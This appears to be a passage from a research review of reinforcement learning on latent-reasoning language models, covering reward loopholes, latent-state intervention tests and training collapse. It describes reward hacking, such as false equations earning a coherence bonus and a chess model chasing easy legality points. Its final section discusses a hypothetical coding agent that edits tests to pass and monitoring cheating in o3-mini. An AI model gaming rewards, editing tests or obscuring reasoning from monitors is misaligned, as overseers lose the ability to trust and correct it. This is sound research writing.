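The coherence bonus in *Beyond Imitation* was partly meant to discourage such shortcuts, but it checks only whether the decoded equations share numbers. Suppose someone buys three red pens and four blue ones at two dollars each, and the model correctly answers 14. The table shows what three sets of decoded equations would earn.

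| Decoded equations | True? | Coherence | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 2 = 14 | Both | 1 | 1.60 |
| 3 + 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 14 | Neither | 1 | 1.60 |
| 7 + 0 = 7 | Yes, but it does no work | 1 | 1.60 |

In the second row, the 9 reappears in the next equation and the 14 matches the answer, so both results count even though both equations are false. In the third row, the 7 counts because it also appears on the left side of its own equation, which the printed formula allows. Under the stricter rule that the paper describes in words, a single "7 + 0 = 7" would score 0, but ten copies in a row would still score 0.9 and the two false equations would still score 1.

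These examples show what the score permits, but Zheng and Lee don't report a model that learned to do either. They also don't report changing the latent states to see whether the answer depends on them.

The process reward in Chang and colleagues' DLR has a different gap, because it checks only the frozen evaluator's answer. Codes that decoded to "the answer is 14" would therefore earn it without containing any reasoning. Their printed examples do contain intermediate steps, but the reward doesn't require them.

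### Swapping latent states between problems

Zhang and colleagues also gave models the latent states from a different question. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters to use five latent states, then tested them on MMLU. For comparison, they also swapped written reasoning between questions.

| Model | Written reasoning: own → swapped | Latent states: own → swapped | Answers that changed: written / latent |
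|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% / 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% / 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% / 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% / 23.1% |

The wrong written reasoning lowered scores by 19 to 50 points, while the wrong latent states lowered them by at most 3.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's latent states are placeholders. That conclusion may be too broad, because they trained these models on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems, and many MMLU questions test knowledge that a model can recall without intermediate steps.

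Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, ran a similar test on 300 problems from GSM8K, the grade-school problem set the latent states were trained for. They tested their own reproduction of DLR before reinforcement learning and Render-of-Thought (RoT), which learns continuous latent states from images of written solutions. They kept the question visible in every row except the last.

| Change | DLR before reinforcement learning | RoT |
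|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 43% |
| Latent states from another problem | 53% | 42% |
| The same latent states for every problem | 53% | 43% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 52% | 1% |
| Latent states removed | 51% | 1% |
| Question hidden, latent states kept | 1% | 2% |

DLR hardly used its codes, yet a decoder given only those codes recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps in the reference solutions, compared with 13% when Wei and colleagues matched the decoded text against a different problem's solution. The codes therefore contained reasoning about the right problem, but the answer hardly depended on it, and a coherence reward cannot detect this.

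RoT failed differently. It needed familiar states in the latent positions, but states from any problem worked, and the decoder recovered only 1% of the steps from them.

Wei and colleagues did not test DLR after reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues showed that the process reward raised DLR's accuracy, but it is still unknown whether the reward made the model use its codes or only made the codes easier to read.

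### The same test before and after reinforcement learning

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, ran the same interventions before and after GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that chose chess moves after four latent states. The reward was −1 for an illegal move or a false claim of checkmate. A legal move earned between 0 and 1, depending on how much worse it was than the best move found by Stockfish, a chess engine. The table shows how often the model's move was legal in 100 test positions.

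| What filled the four latent positions | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latent states | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed average vector | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44% | 57% |
| A padding token's embedding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

GRPO improved the model by about ten points here, and the whole gain remained when an average vector replaced the latent states. The states also barely varied between positions on the board. Their average cosine similarity, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, was 0.992 before and after GRPO. Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the model's weights rather than its use of the latent states.

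The DLR results fit this explanation. DLR still solved 51% of the sample with its codes removed. The same base model, trained to answer directly, scored 26.2% on the full GSM8K test. Training with latent states may therefore improve a model even if it does not use them later, although the two figures come from different training procedures.

In the chess model's main run, GRPO adjusted only the probabilities of the written tokens, so the reward could not directly improve the latent states. In another run, Kshirsagar let the reward train the latent steps directly by replacing the latent states with words sampled using Gumbel noise. The share of legal moves rose from 44% to 50%, a smaller gain than in the main run. This may mean that the latent steps could contribute little, but the method used an approximate gradient known to be biased, and each result comes from a single training run.

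### Evidence that some latent states matter

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, which introduced Switch-GRPO, reached a more favourable conclusion about mathematics. According to Kshirsagar's summary, its test used only problems that the model had solved with latent steps. Replacing the latent states with random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy from 100% to 90.5%, skipping the latent step lowered it to 81.0%, and replacing the states with zeros lowered it to 33.3%. These figures would fit a sample of only 21 problems, in which case the random vectors caused two wrong answers.

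The strongest evidence that latent states can carry an intermediate result comes from *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026). It used short tasks in which each step updates a running value. It paired problems that had the same last step but a different value before it. Suppose the last step adds 3 and the running value is 4 in one problem and 6 in the other, so the right answers are 7 and 9. If copying activations from the second problem into the first makes the model answer 9, those activations must have carried the 6.

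Copying in another problem's activations at the first latent state changed the model's answer to that problem's answer in 80.1% of cases. The rate was 71.5% at the second latent state, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth. It was highest, at 90.1%, at the marker before the latent states, so the model had probably computed much of the intermediate value before its first latent step.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the chess and MMLU results. It is harder to get the answer from the question alone in a sequential task than in a multiple-choice question, so a model needs its latent states more in the sequential task.

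The result also depends on what replaces the latent states. Zeros caused by far the largest drop in both the chess model and the Switch-GRPO model. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found something similar in models that reason about images. Noise or a single shared vector barely changed the answers, but in one model, values close to zero made the output repetitive and sharply reduced accuracy. Models don't normally receive such inputs, so a failure may show only that the inputs disrupt them. RoT failed in the same way on random vectors, even though its answers did not depend on which problem its latent states came from.

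Replacing the latent states with states from another problem is a better test because the model was trained on that kind of input. If accuracy holds up, the model did not need the original states, though it might have used them and had another way to reach the answer. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) replaced latent states in four visual models and found that each model had at least one uninformative replacement that left accuracy about the same.

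### One path or several?

A reward for a correct answer also doesn't show whether a model using soft tokens explored several paths or followed only one. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* compared a model's next-word predictions from a soft token with its predictions from each of the two most probable words mixed into it. The paper measured the difference at nearly a million reasoning steps using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

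The divergence between the model's predictions from a mixture and its predictions from the most probable word alone was usually close to zero. For the second most probable word, the divergence was often close to the maximum. For example, if a mixture was 60% "add" and 30% "multiply", the model would usually continue as if the input were just "add".

Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because a mixture that is 99% one word is almost the same as that word's embedding. The models had also not been trained on soft tokens, so reinforcement learning could in principle teach them to follow both paths. Results from Butt and colleagues show little sign of this, since fuzzy tokens worked about as well as soft ones.

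### Pushing a flawed reward too far

A flawed reward can still improve a model if training doesn't push on it too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. When they optimised by picking the best of many samples, the large model's score followed

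$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, the true score would peak at 2.5 when $d$ is 5 and be back at zero when $d$ is 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. In their experiments, a KL penalty did not raise the true score at a given distance from the original model, so it had much the same effect as stopping early.

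A reward that doesn't use a learned scorer can also fail. Kshirsagar first trained a version of the chess model that reasoned in words, using a reward that added points for a legal move to points for a good one. The model learned to collect the easy points for legality, and its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar then gave points for quality only if the move was legal, much as ATP-Latent gives its coherence bonus only if the answer is correct.

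Even this stricter reward mostly improved the easier skill of making legal moves. An illegal move earns −1 and a very bad legal move earns about 0.02, so replacing the first with the second gains more than a full point. In the main evaluation, the latent-reasoning model's share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the model still chose Stockfish's best move only 9% or 10% of the time. False claims of checkmate fell from 19 to zero, but none of the 100 test positions was a checkmate, so a model that had simply stopped claiming checkmate would get the same result.

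In Özeren and Assenmacher's value-head experiment, still the clearest warning about rewards computed from latent states, the predicted reward rose but accuracy did not. Models trained against detectors of their internal states can also learn states that the detectors miss. ATP-Latent's reinforcement learning was fairly short, at one pass through about 77,000 problems. Even if the model did not exploit the coherence score in that time, it might do so in a longer run, especially because GRPO's normalisation magnifies the bonus when every answer in a group is correct.

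### Checking the equations and the decoder

The simplest remedy for false equations is a program that checks that every equation is true, that every number used comes from the question or an earlier result, and that every result feeds into a later equation or the answer. In the pen example, only the first row would pass. These checks would also reject some good solutions, such as one that uses the 60 minutes in an hour, unless they allowed common constants. Zheng and Lee don't test a reward based on these checks. The checks also wouldn't show that the model used the equations, because DLR's codes could decode to true equations and still have no effect on the answer.

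Another remedy is to stop training the decoder during reinforcement learning. If the decoder kept learning alongside the model, the two could develop an encoding in which almost any vector decodes to a neat equation. ATP-Latent avoids this by training its decoder beforehand. During supervised training, DLR also prevents the decoder's errors from changing the reasoning model. But both methods still use the decoder to compute the reward, so training can find latent states that earn a high reward because the decoder misreads them. A second decoder that isn't used to compute the reward could help detect this. If the first decoder produced more and more coherent equations and the second did not, the reward would probably no longer reflect what the states contain.

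Refitting a learned scorer on newly checked answers should help for a similar reason, since it can correct errors that the model has begun to exploit. Han and colleagues did this successfully with models that reason in text, but it did not fix Özeren and Assenmacher's value head.

### Making the answer depend on the latent states

CALR, a method proposed by Wei and colleagues, tries to remove the shortcut. It first compresses images of written solutions into 32 vectors and trains a reader to recover the answer and the steps from those vectors alone. The reader is then frozen, and a reasoning model learns to produce 32 latent states from only the question. An ordinary supervised loss rewards the model when the frozen reader can recover the right answer and steps from those states. Because the reader never sees the question, it cannot bypass the states by going directly from question to answer.

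With a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, CALR scored 63.8% on GSM8K. DLR scored 63.3% after reinforcement learning, using only about six codes per problem. In the 300-problem test, replacing CALR's latent states with those from another problem lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the final model still received the question. Hiding the question instead lowered accuracy only to 61.9%.

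This shows that the answer depends on the latent states, but not that they contain reasoning, since they could store only the final answer. A decoder recovered 74% of the reference solutions' arithmetic steps from them, which suggests they hold more than the answer. But the decoder had also helped train them, so this figure may be too favourable.

A reinforcement learning version could reward a rollout when a frozen reader that isn't given the question gets the right answer from the rollout's latent states. Hiding the question from DLR's evaluator would be a similar change. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues have tried this. The reward would still need a check on the steps, because latent states containing only the answer would earn it.

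Interventions could also become part of the reward. A model might earn a bonus only if swapping in another problem's latent states changes its answer. CALR uses interventions in training, but only to decide when to let the final model's answer errors start shaping the latent states. Every 500 steps, Wei and colleagues zero or swap the earlier latent states on 200 problems and check whether accuracy falls by at least three points. If the model hasn't passed this check by step 8,000, training goes ahead anyway.

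The model could easily exploit a bonus for any change in the answer by learning to give a wrong answer whenever its latent states didn't match the question, and otherwise answering directly from the question as before. Predicting what the new answer should be would be safer, as Wei and colleagues did in another test of CALR. They paired problems with the same final answer but different first results, copied the latent states for the first result from one problem to the other, and let the model produce the remaining states.

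Suppose the original problem is the one about pens, (3 + 4) × 2 = 14, and the other is (12 − 2) + 4 = 14. If the model uses the 10 copied from the other problem in the original calculation, it should answer 10 × 2 = 20, which is neither problem's answer. CALR gave the predicted answer in 75% of cases on one set of 120 problems and 80% on another. When Wei and colleagues made the same replacement only in the reader's input, without letting the model recompute the later states, the rate was 0.8%.

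A reward based on this test would be much harder to earn with idle latent states, because a model that took a shortcut from the question would still answer 14. It would also take more data preparation and compute, since each problem would need a suitable partner and a known sequence of operations, and each rollout would need a second run with the copied states. Wei and colleagues used the test only to evaluate a finished model, so it is not yet known whether the test would remain reliable as a training target.

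## Why does training on latent states collapse, and what has steadied it?

In *Latent-GRPO*, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary GRPO to two latent-reasoning models, and training collapsed every time. The models reason in soft tokens, each a mixture of up to ten words, and then write the answer as text. They tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

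Both models first go through a long stage of supervised training, Latent-SFT, to learn to reason in soft tokens. This stage includes Gumbel noise, so the models are used to noisy mixtures before reinforcement learning begins, much as ATP-Latent's decoder is used to noisy vectors. Deng and colleagues consider the stage essential because reinforcement learning alone does not teach a model that reasons in words to reason in mixtures. But Latent-SFT did not prevent collapse, which they attribute to three causes, and they propose a remedy for each.

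### Rollouts that never finish

Noise can produce soft tokens that the model cannot interpret. The model may then generate rambling text until it reaches the length limit, without answering.

Zheng and colleagues found that SofT-GRPO was sensitive to how much it mixed words. They normally mixed at most five words, chosen from the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability, and used a Gumbel temperature of 0.1. Training collapsed when they removed the 95% limit or raised the temperature to 0.25. In both runs, the model's predictions drifted much further from the reference copy than usual. Rounding errors can also make training collapse, but they usually leave a clear gap between the model that generates the rollouts and the model being updated. That gap was tiny here, so Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapses to soft tokens that the model could no longer process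 properly.

In the earlier example, where noise favoured "multiply", that word would make up 99% of the soft token at a temperature of 0.1 and 88% at 0.25. So SofT-GRPO was stable in a setting where soft tokens are close to ordinary words.

The kind of noise mattered too. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% accuracy on five mathematics tests before training. Its average was 61.4% after training with Gumbel noise, 56.8% with Dirichlet noise, which draws a random set of word weights around the model's own, and 53.8% with Gaussian noise on the probabilities.

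Deng and colleagues exclude unfinished rollouts from the group's mean and standard deviation and give them an advantage of zero. If two of eight rollouts are right, two are wrong and four never finish, they compute the mean and standard deviation from only the four that finished.

| Rollouts | Advantage in standard GRPO | With unfinished rollouts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | +1.73 | +1.00 |
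| Two finished but wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Four unfinished | −0.58 | 0 |

This stops failed explorations from distorting the comparison between finished answers, but it also means that training never directly discourages the model from running on. If four rollouts were right and the other four never finished, standard GRPO would give the right ones an advantage of +1 and the unfinished ones −1, whereas with this version the model would learn nothing from the group.

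The rule can also discard sound but long solutions. The seven-billion-parameter model was limited to 4,096 tokens during training, and its answers on AIME 2024 averaged 2,548 tokens afterward. Deng and colleagues do not report a run without this remedy, so its contribution is unknown.

### Updates that seem to point the wrong way

Their second explanation concerns the direction of SofT-GRPO's updates. For each word, the noisy log-probability $g_i$ from the rollout serves as a target, and the margin is how far it lies above the model's current log-probability:

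$$\Delta_i = g_i - \log p_i$$

Before the first update, the margin is simply the noise. For a rollout with advantage $\hat{A}$, the push on the word's log-probability is proportional to

$$\hat{A}\,\big(1 - e^{-\Delta_i}\big)$$

If the margin is negative, a successful rollout lowers the word's log-probability and a failed one raises it. A standard Gumbel draw is negative with probability $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. With ten words in a mixture, about 99% of latent steps would include at least one word with a negative draw. Deng and colleagues regard these updates as misdirected, because a successful rollout should reinforce the words that went into it.

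The remedy, one-sided noise, clips each Gumbel draw to between −1.5 and 3, then adds slightly more than 1.5 to make it positive. Training then pushes every word in a mixture up if the mixture succeeded and down if it failed. If later updates carry a word past its target, the method reverses the sign of the gradient to keep pushing in the same direction.

The original update is not a mistake. In the earlier example, the noise for "divide" was −0.3, so the rollout used a mixture with less "divide" than usual. If that rollout succeeded, that is evidence for using less "divide", and an unbiased gradient should lower its probability. The factor $1 - e^{-\Delta_i}$ also averages exactly zero over Gumbel draws, so if a word's weight has no effect on the reward, its upward and downward pushes cancel over many rollouts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their version is a surrogate, not an exact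 probability density.

One-sided noise hardly changes what the model explores. Adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the mixture unchanged, so apart from the clipping, the model receives the same soft tokens as before. The difference is in the update, which can be split into two parts. For a draw $\varepsilon$ within the clipping range, and leaving out the tiny extra amount,

$$1 - e^{-(\varepsilon + 1.5)} \approx 0.22\,\big(1 - e^{-\varepsilon}\big) + 0.78$$

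The first part is the original update at 22% of its size. The second part pushes every word in the mixture equally, regardless of how the noise affected it. But probabilities must add up to 1, so these words can all become more probable only if words outside the mixture become less probable. The table, calculated from the published formulas, shows the effect on the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, for a successful rollout and a vocabulary of only these three words.

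| Word | Probability | Noise | Original push on the score | One-sided push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.17 | −0.66 |
| multiply | 0.3 | +1.4 | +0.58 | +0.21 |
| divide | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.41 | +0.45 |

The one-sided update favours "divide", which the noise demoted, over "multiply", and mostly evens out the three probabilities. Deng and colleagues note that competition between words can stop some of the selected words' scores from rising, but they do not discuss the probabilities evening out.

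Despite these objections, one-sided noise works. When Deng and colleagues removed it, validation accuracy fell sharply, answer lengths became much less controlled, and training eventually collapsed on both models. This did more damage than the other ablation they tested.

The reason may be the size of the pushes rather than their direction. With draws clipped to the same range, the original factor runs from −3.48 to +0.95, so one very low draw can outweigh several high ones. The one-sided factor stays between 0 and 0.99. An unbiased gradient can be too noisy to learn from, so a biased one that varies less may train better. A run that shrank the large negative pushes without changing their sign would help separate the two explanations, but Deng and colleagues do not report one. Zheng and colleagues successfully trained three models with the original update at their usual settings, so it does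 not always cause collapse.

### Correct steps that average into a wrong one

The third cause is that a problem can have several good solutions. In the duck problem, the model can begin with 16 − 3 or with 3 + 4. Suppose the latent vector (2, 0) leads it to subtract, (0, 2) leads it to add, and it can only use vectors within a distance of 1 from either. If rollouts of both kinds succeed, training pulls the first latent state towards both vectors. If the pulls are equal, the state settles at their average, (1, 1), which is 1.41 away from each and leads to neither calculation.

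A model that reasons in words avoids this problem because, even if it gives each opening a probability of one half, it draws one and continues from there. Adding noise gives a latent-reasoning model some of the same protection by tilting each mixture towards one word. But Deng and colleagues ran their main tests without noise, so their models fed back the plain average.

They expect the most harm at the first latent step, where every rollout has the same text before it. At later steps, the rollouts have different histories, so their updates no longer conflict over the same state. Their remedy therefore applies only to the first step. Of the successful rollouts, only the one with the highest average log-probability per token adjusts the first latent state. Failed rollouts still adjust it, and every finished rollout adjusts the later steps as usual.

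Without this remedy, the one-billion-parameter model still improved, but by less and with less stable training. The larger model became severely unstable early in training. This fits the explanation if averaging does more harm on harder problems, as Deng and colleagues suggest, but they do not report checking whether the first latent state lay between two solutions. Averaging may also do less harm in some models, since an earlier study found that models follow mainly the most probable word in a soft token, although that study did not use models trained on mixtures.

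### Results with all three remedies

The smaller model's figures below are averages over GSM8K, GSM8K-hard, SVAMP and MultiArith. The larger model's are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA. Length is the average number of reasoning tokens, counting each soft token as one.

| Training | 1B accuracy | 1B length | 7B accuracy | 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, before reinforcement learning | 52.70% | 63 | 29.91% | 4,798 |
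| Written, GRPO | 57.98% | 94 | 37.45% | 5,466 |
| Latent, before reinforcement learning | 50.46% | 20 | 26.95% | 1,309 |
| Latent, SofT-GRPO | 50.73% | 20 | 24.38% | 1,491 |
| Latent, Latent-GRPO | 58.32% | 21 | 41.72% | 1,649 |

Latent-GRPO raised accuracy by 7.86 points on the smaller model and 14.77 on the larger one, and the reasoning stayed three to four times shorter than with GRPO on text. The smaller model beat written reasoning by only 0.34 points and did worse on SVAMP (56.50% against 60.78%). In these experiments, GRPO on text collapsed early, while Latent-GRPO stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

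The larger model's 4.27-point lead is more substantial, but answer length may have contributed to it. Written answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,500 tokens, close to the training limit of 8,192. If the tests had a similar limit, some would have been cut off.

SofT-GRPO did much worse in Deng and colleagues' experiments than in Zheng and colleagues' own. In the latter, it beat text-based GRPO by 0.05 to 0.23 points at pass@1 on each of three models, and by 1.74 to 2.79 points at pass@32, though training took two to three times as long. Zheng and colleagues started from models that reasoned in words and kept the noise on during tests, whereas Deng and colleagues started from models trained on soft tokens and switched the noise off. SofT-GRPO may depend on the noise, or on soft tokens that stay close to single words.

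Latent-GRPO lets one successful rollout decide the first step, but this does not seem to have narrowed the range of solutions. With noise switched on for testing, its larger model solved 50.0% of AIME 2024 problems in at least one of 64 attempts, compared with 23.3% for GRPO on text. On AIME 2025, the figures were 53.3% and 30.0%. The noise clearly lowered the model's accuracy on single attempts, so it helps only when the model can try a problem many times.

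### Small changes to long vectors

SofT-GRPO and Latent-GRPO compute probabilities for five or ten words at each latent step. Methods with Gaussian noise compute the density of a vector with thousands of coordinates, which can make GRPO's clipping unreliable. The figures in this part are calculated, not measured in an experiment.

Suppose an update shifts a latent state's noiseless vector by $\delta$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. The ratio $r$ compares the sampled state's density after the update with its density before. If the sampled noise was $\sigma z$, where $z$ contains independent standard Gaussian numbers, the formula for a Gaussian gives

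$$\log r = \frac{z \cdot \delta}{\sigma} - \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Across samples, $\log r$ has standard deviation $s = \lVert \delta \rVert / \sigma$ and mean $-s^2/2$. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relationship for image and video generation models. If each of $D$ coordinates moves by only $0.01\sigma$, then $s = 0.01\sqrt{D}$.

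| Coordinates | Mean of log-ratio | Standard deviation | Share of ratios outside 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.00005 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 100 | −0.005 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 512 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 2,048 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 66% |
| 4,096 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 76% |

With 2,048 coordinates, shifting each by one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation puts about two thirds of the ratios outside the band of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping then removes the update for 26% of states in successful rollouts (those with ratios above 1.2) and 39% in failed ones (those with ratios below 0.8). Other states outside the band still affect training, sometimes too heavily. For example, a state whose log ratio is two standard deviations above the mean has a ratio of 2.2, and clipping does not limit its influence if the rollout failed.

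This affects only training that reuses rollouts, because every ratio is exactly 1 before the first update. It also depends on how far real updates move the latent states. *LaST-R1* (2026), which trains latent reasoning for robot control, defines its ratio from this kind of Gaussian, with a fixed variance across all coordinates of each latent state.

Wu and colleagues follow earlier work in averaging the log-density over the coordinates, which replaces $r$ with $r^{1/D}$. With $D = 2{,}048$ coordinates, the standard deviation of the log-ratio falls from 0.45 to about 0.0002. The ratio then almost never leaves the band of 0.8 to 1.2, so clipping has no effect unless the band is much narrower. They also choose how to add noise at each step so that a given change in the model's output changes the sampling distribution as little as possible.

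Other methods avoid computing probability densities over long vectors. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* computes ratios only for written tokens, and Jung uses dropout to create variation. With Gumbel noise on five words, changing each log-probability by 0.01 gives the log-ratio a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

### Latent states that become alike

Latent states can also collapse during supervised training, before any reward is involved. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Coconut with increasing numbers of latent states. Accuracy generally improved up to four states, but with five, training sometimes failed and accuracy fell to 12.5%.

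The average distance between the five latent states was 28.3 in a normal run but 4.2 in a failed run, where the states had become almost identical. Their average distance from the centre of the model's word embeddings had also grown, from 28.3 to 39.4. The most probable words for the failed states were mostly numbers, with almost no operators. For the egg problem, such states might contain 3, 12 and 5, but not whether to multiply or subtract.

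SIM-CoT's decoder addresses this, because it has to recover each written step from the matching latent state alone. Training passes the decoder's errors back to the latent states, which penalises identical states for different steps. The finished model does not need the decoder. With SIM-CoT, the average distance between the five states rose to 32.8, and their distance from the centre of the embeddings was 29.8. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 44.8% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and from 33.2% to 42.2% for a one-billion-parameter Llama version. Training also remained stable with eight latent states, each made of two vectors.

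A stronger decoder did not help. With CODI and a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 52.7% without a decoder, 56.1% with a decoder of the same size, and 50.0% with an eight-billion-parameter decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder built from the same model represents information in the same way as that model.

Matching each latent state to one written step leaves some states unmatched when there are fewer steps than states. According to *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), this was true of 99% of the training problems, which had fewer steps than the six latent states. The last three states in SIM-CoT had an average cosine similarity of 0.805, compared with 0.591 for the earlier ones. CODI's states alternated between two patterns. Similarity averaged 0.693 among the odd-numbered states and 0.800 among the even-numbered ones, but only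 0.250 between the two groups. To address this, the paper lets each latent state draw on several written steps, so the later states also have something to learn.

SIM-CoT's experiments did not include reinforcement learning, and a reward for correct answers may not separate latent states that are already alike. In Kshirsagar's chess model, the latent states for different board positions were almost identical both before and after GRPO.

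### Losing variety

Training can also raise a model's accuracy while the model loses some of the solutions it could find before. *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five sets of programming problems. The study used pass@128 and had GPT-5 judge the share of sampled trajectories that used distinct strategies.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Distinct strategies |
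|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 76.4% | 29% |
| GRPO on text | 67.7% | 73.2% | 18% |
| SofT-GRPO | 66.1% | 71.4% | 22% |
| LaVAE-RL | 35.2% | 44.6% | 40% |
| LaDi-RL | 77.1% | 86.1% | 52% |

Models trained with GRPO or SofT-GRPO did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems with 128. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that SofT-GRPO improved pass@32 on mathematics. They also found that the model's uncertainty about the next word fell almost to zero under GRPO on text but held steady under SofT-GRPO. Uncertainty about individual words may not ensure varied strategies, because a model can phrase the same solution in many ways.

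LaDi-RL uses a diffusion model, like those in the robotics work, to generate its reasoning as a block of latent vectors in about ten refinement steps. A language model then writes the answer from these vectors. Each refinement step adds Gaussian noise, so the step has a probability that GRPO can adjust. A diffusion model can settle on one of several solutions as it refines the noise, so it is less likely to average them.

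The comparison model LaVAE-RL produces the latent block in a single step. It used more varied strategies than the models trained on words but was wrong far more often, so variety alone is not a sign of good reasoning. Its accuracy was only 32.7% even before reinforcement learning, so the main failure came earlier.

During rollouts, LaDi-RL also pushes similar latent trajectories apart. Two trajectories a distance $d$ apart repel each other with a strength proportional to

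$$2\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{2m^2}\right)e^{-d^2/2m^2}$$

multiplied by the vector between them, where $m$ is the median distance in the group. The push is strongest in the early refinement steps and fades later. As printed, the formula also pulls pairs slightly together when they are more than 1.41 times the median distance apart. Removing this guidance lowered accuracy by 4.1, 1.9 and 3.3 points on three of the programming tests.

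A wrong answer can come from poor latent reasoning or from a mistake in writing the text. To tell these apart, Kang and colleagues sample four latent trajectories for each problem and write four answers from each. A latent trajectory's reward is the average reward of its four answers, while each answer is compared only with the other three from the same trajectory. Suppose one trajectory leads to correct code 75% of the time and another 25%. The chance that the better trajectory does not score higher is 44% with one answer from each, and 11% with four.

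Average accuracy was 60.0% without this arrangement, 68.5% with four trajectories and one answer each, 63.5% with one trajectory and four answers, and 77.1% with four trajectories and four answers each. The last version also used the most samples, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

LaDi-RL also averaged higher on mathematics, at 43.45% against 37.73% for GRPO on text. But the untrained seven-billion-parameter model scored only 15.7% on AIME 2024 in these tests, while Zheng and colleagues measured 55.7% for the same model. The test settings apparently lowered its score, perhaps by limiting answer length, as in the experiments on looped models. The programming results are therefore better evidence for the method.

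### Freezing or separating the weights

Kang and colleagues also applied the reward only to the latent part of LaDi-RL, to test whether one network can safely produce both the latent states and the answer. With shared weights, average accuracy on three programming tests fell from 65.1% to 46.2%. With a separate copy of the network for the latent part, it rose to 70.3%. They attribute the collapse to the shared network getting too little training on writing answers.

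Shan, Chen and colleagues go further and freeze the main model in *Latent-Space Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026). Their method, DeepLatent Reasoning, is unrelated to Chang and colleagues' DLR. A 1.3-billion-parameter assistant model is trained to produce latent trajectories, and a small trained layer converts them for a frozen 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which writes the answer. The main model's weights never change, so training cannot erase what it has already learned.

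With its main model frozen, DeepLatent Reasoning scored 55.4% on GSM8K and 22.1% on MATH, compared with 46.2% and 15.7% for GRPO on text. When Shan and colleagues also trained the main model, GSM8K accuracy rose slightly, to 56.1%. They rate stability as "High" with the main model frozen and "Low" without, but give no measurements or training curves for this comparison. Freezing therefore appears to lower GSM8K accuracy only slightly, but how much it improves stability is unclear.

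Freezing the main model did not keep the assistant's trajectories varied. Shan and colleagues report that without an extra loss, the trajectories collapsed into a narrow region, and that removing this loss lowered MATH accuracy by 4.7 points. For trajectories $T_1, \dots, T_G$ in a group, the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{G} \log \frac{\exp(T_k \cdot T_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} \exp(T_k \cdot T_j)}$$

The loss is low when each trajectory's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others. The model can lower the loss by making the trajectories point in different directions or by making them longer. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, each contributes 0.64 to the loss. Stretching both to a length of 10 reduces that to about 0.00005, although they still point in almost the same direction. Scaling the vectors to a fixed length before computing the loss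 would prevent the model from lowering it by making them longer.

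## What happens to human oversight when hidden reasoning is rewarded?

The rewards described so far are meant to improve a model's answers, but people who rely on a model may also need to know how it reached them. Suppose a coding agent can't fix a bug, so it edits the tests to make the broken program pass. Its actions may look like an ordinary repair. But if it reasons in text, it may write that it is giving up on the bug and changing the tests, and anyone reading along can stop it.

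A model's reasoning is usually read by another language model, called a monitor. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a monitor to catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on coding tasks. They found that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor is the weaker model. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

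### Why written reasoning is useful but incomplete
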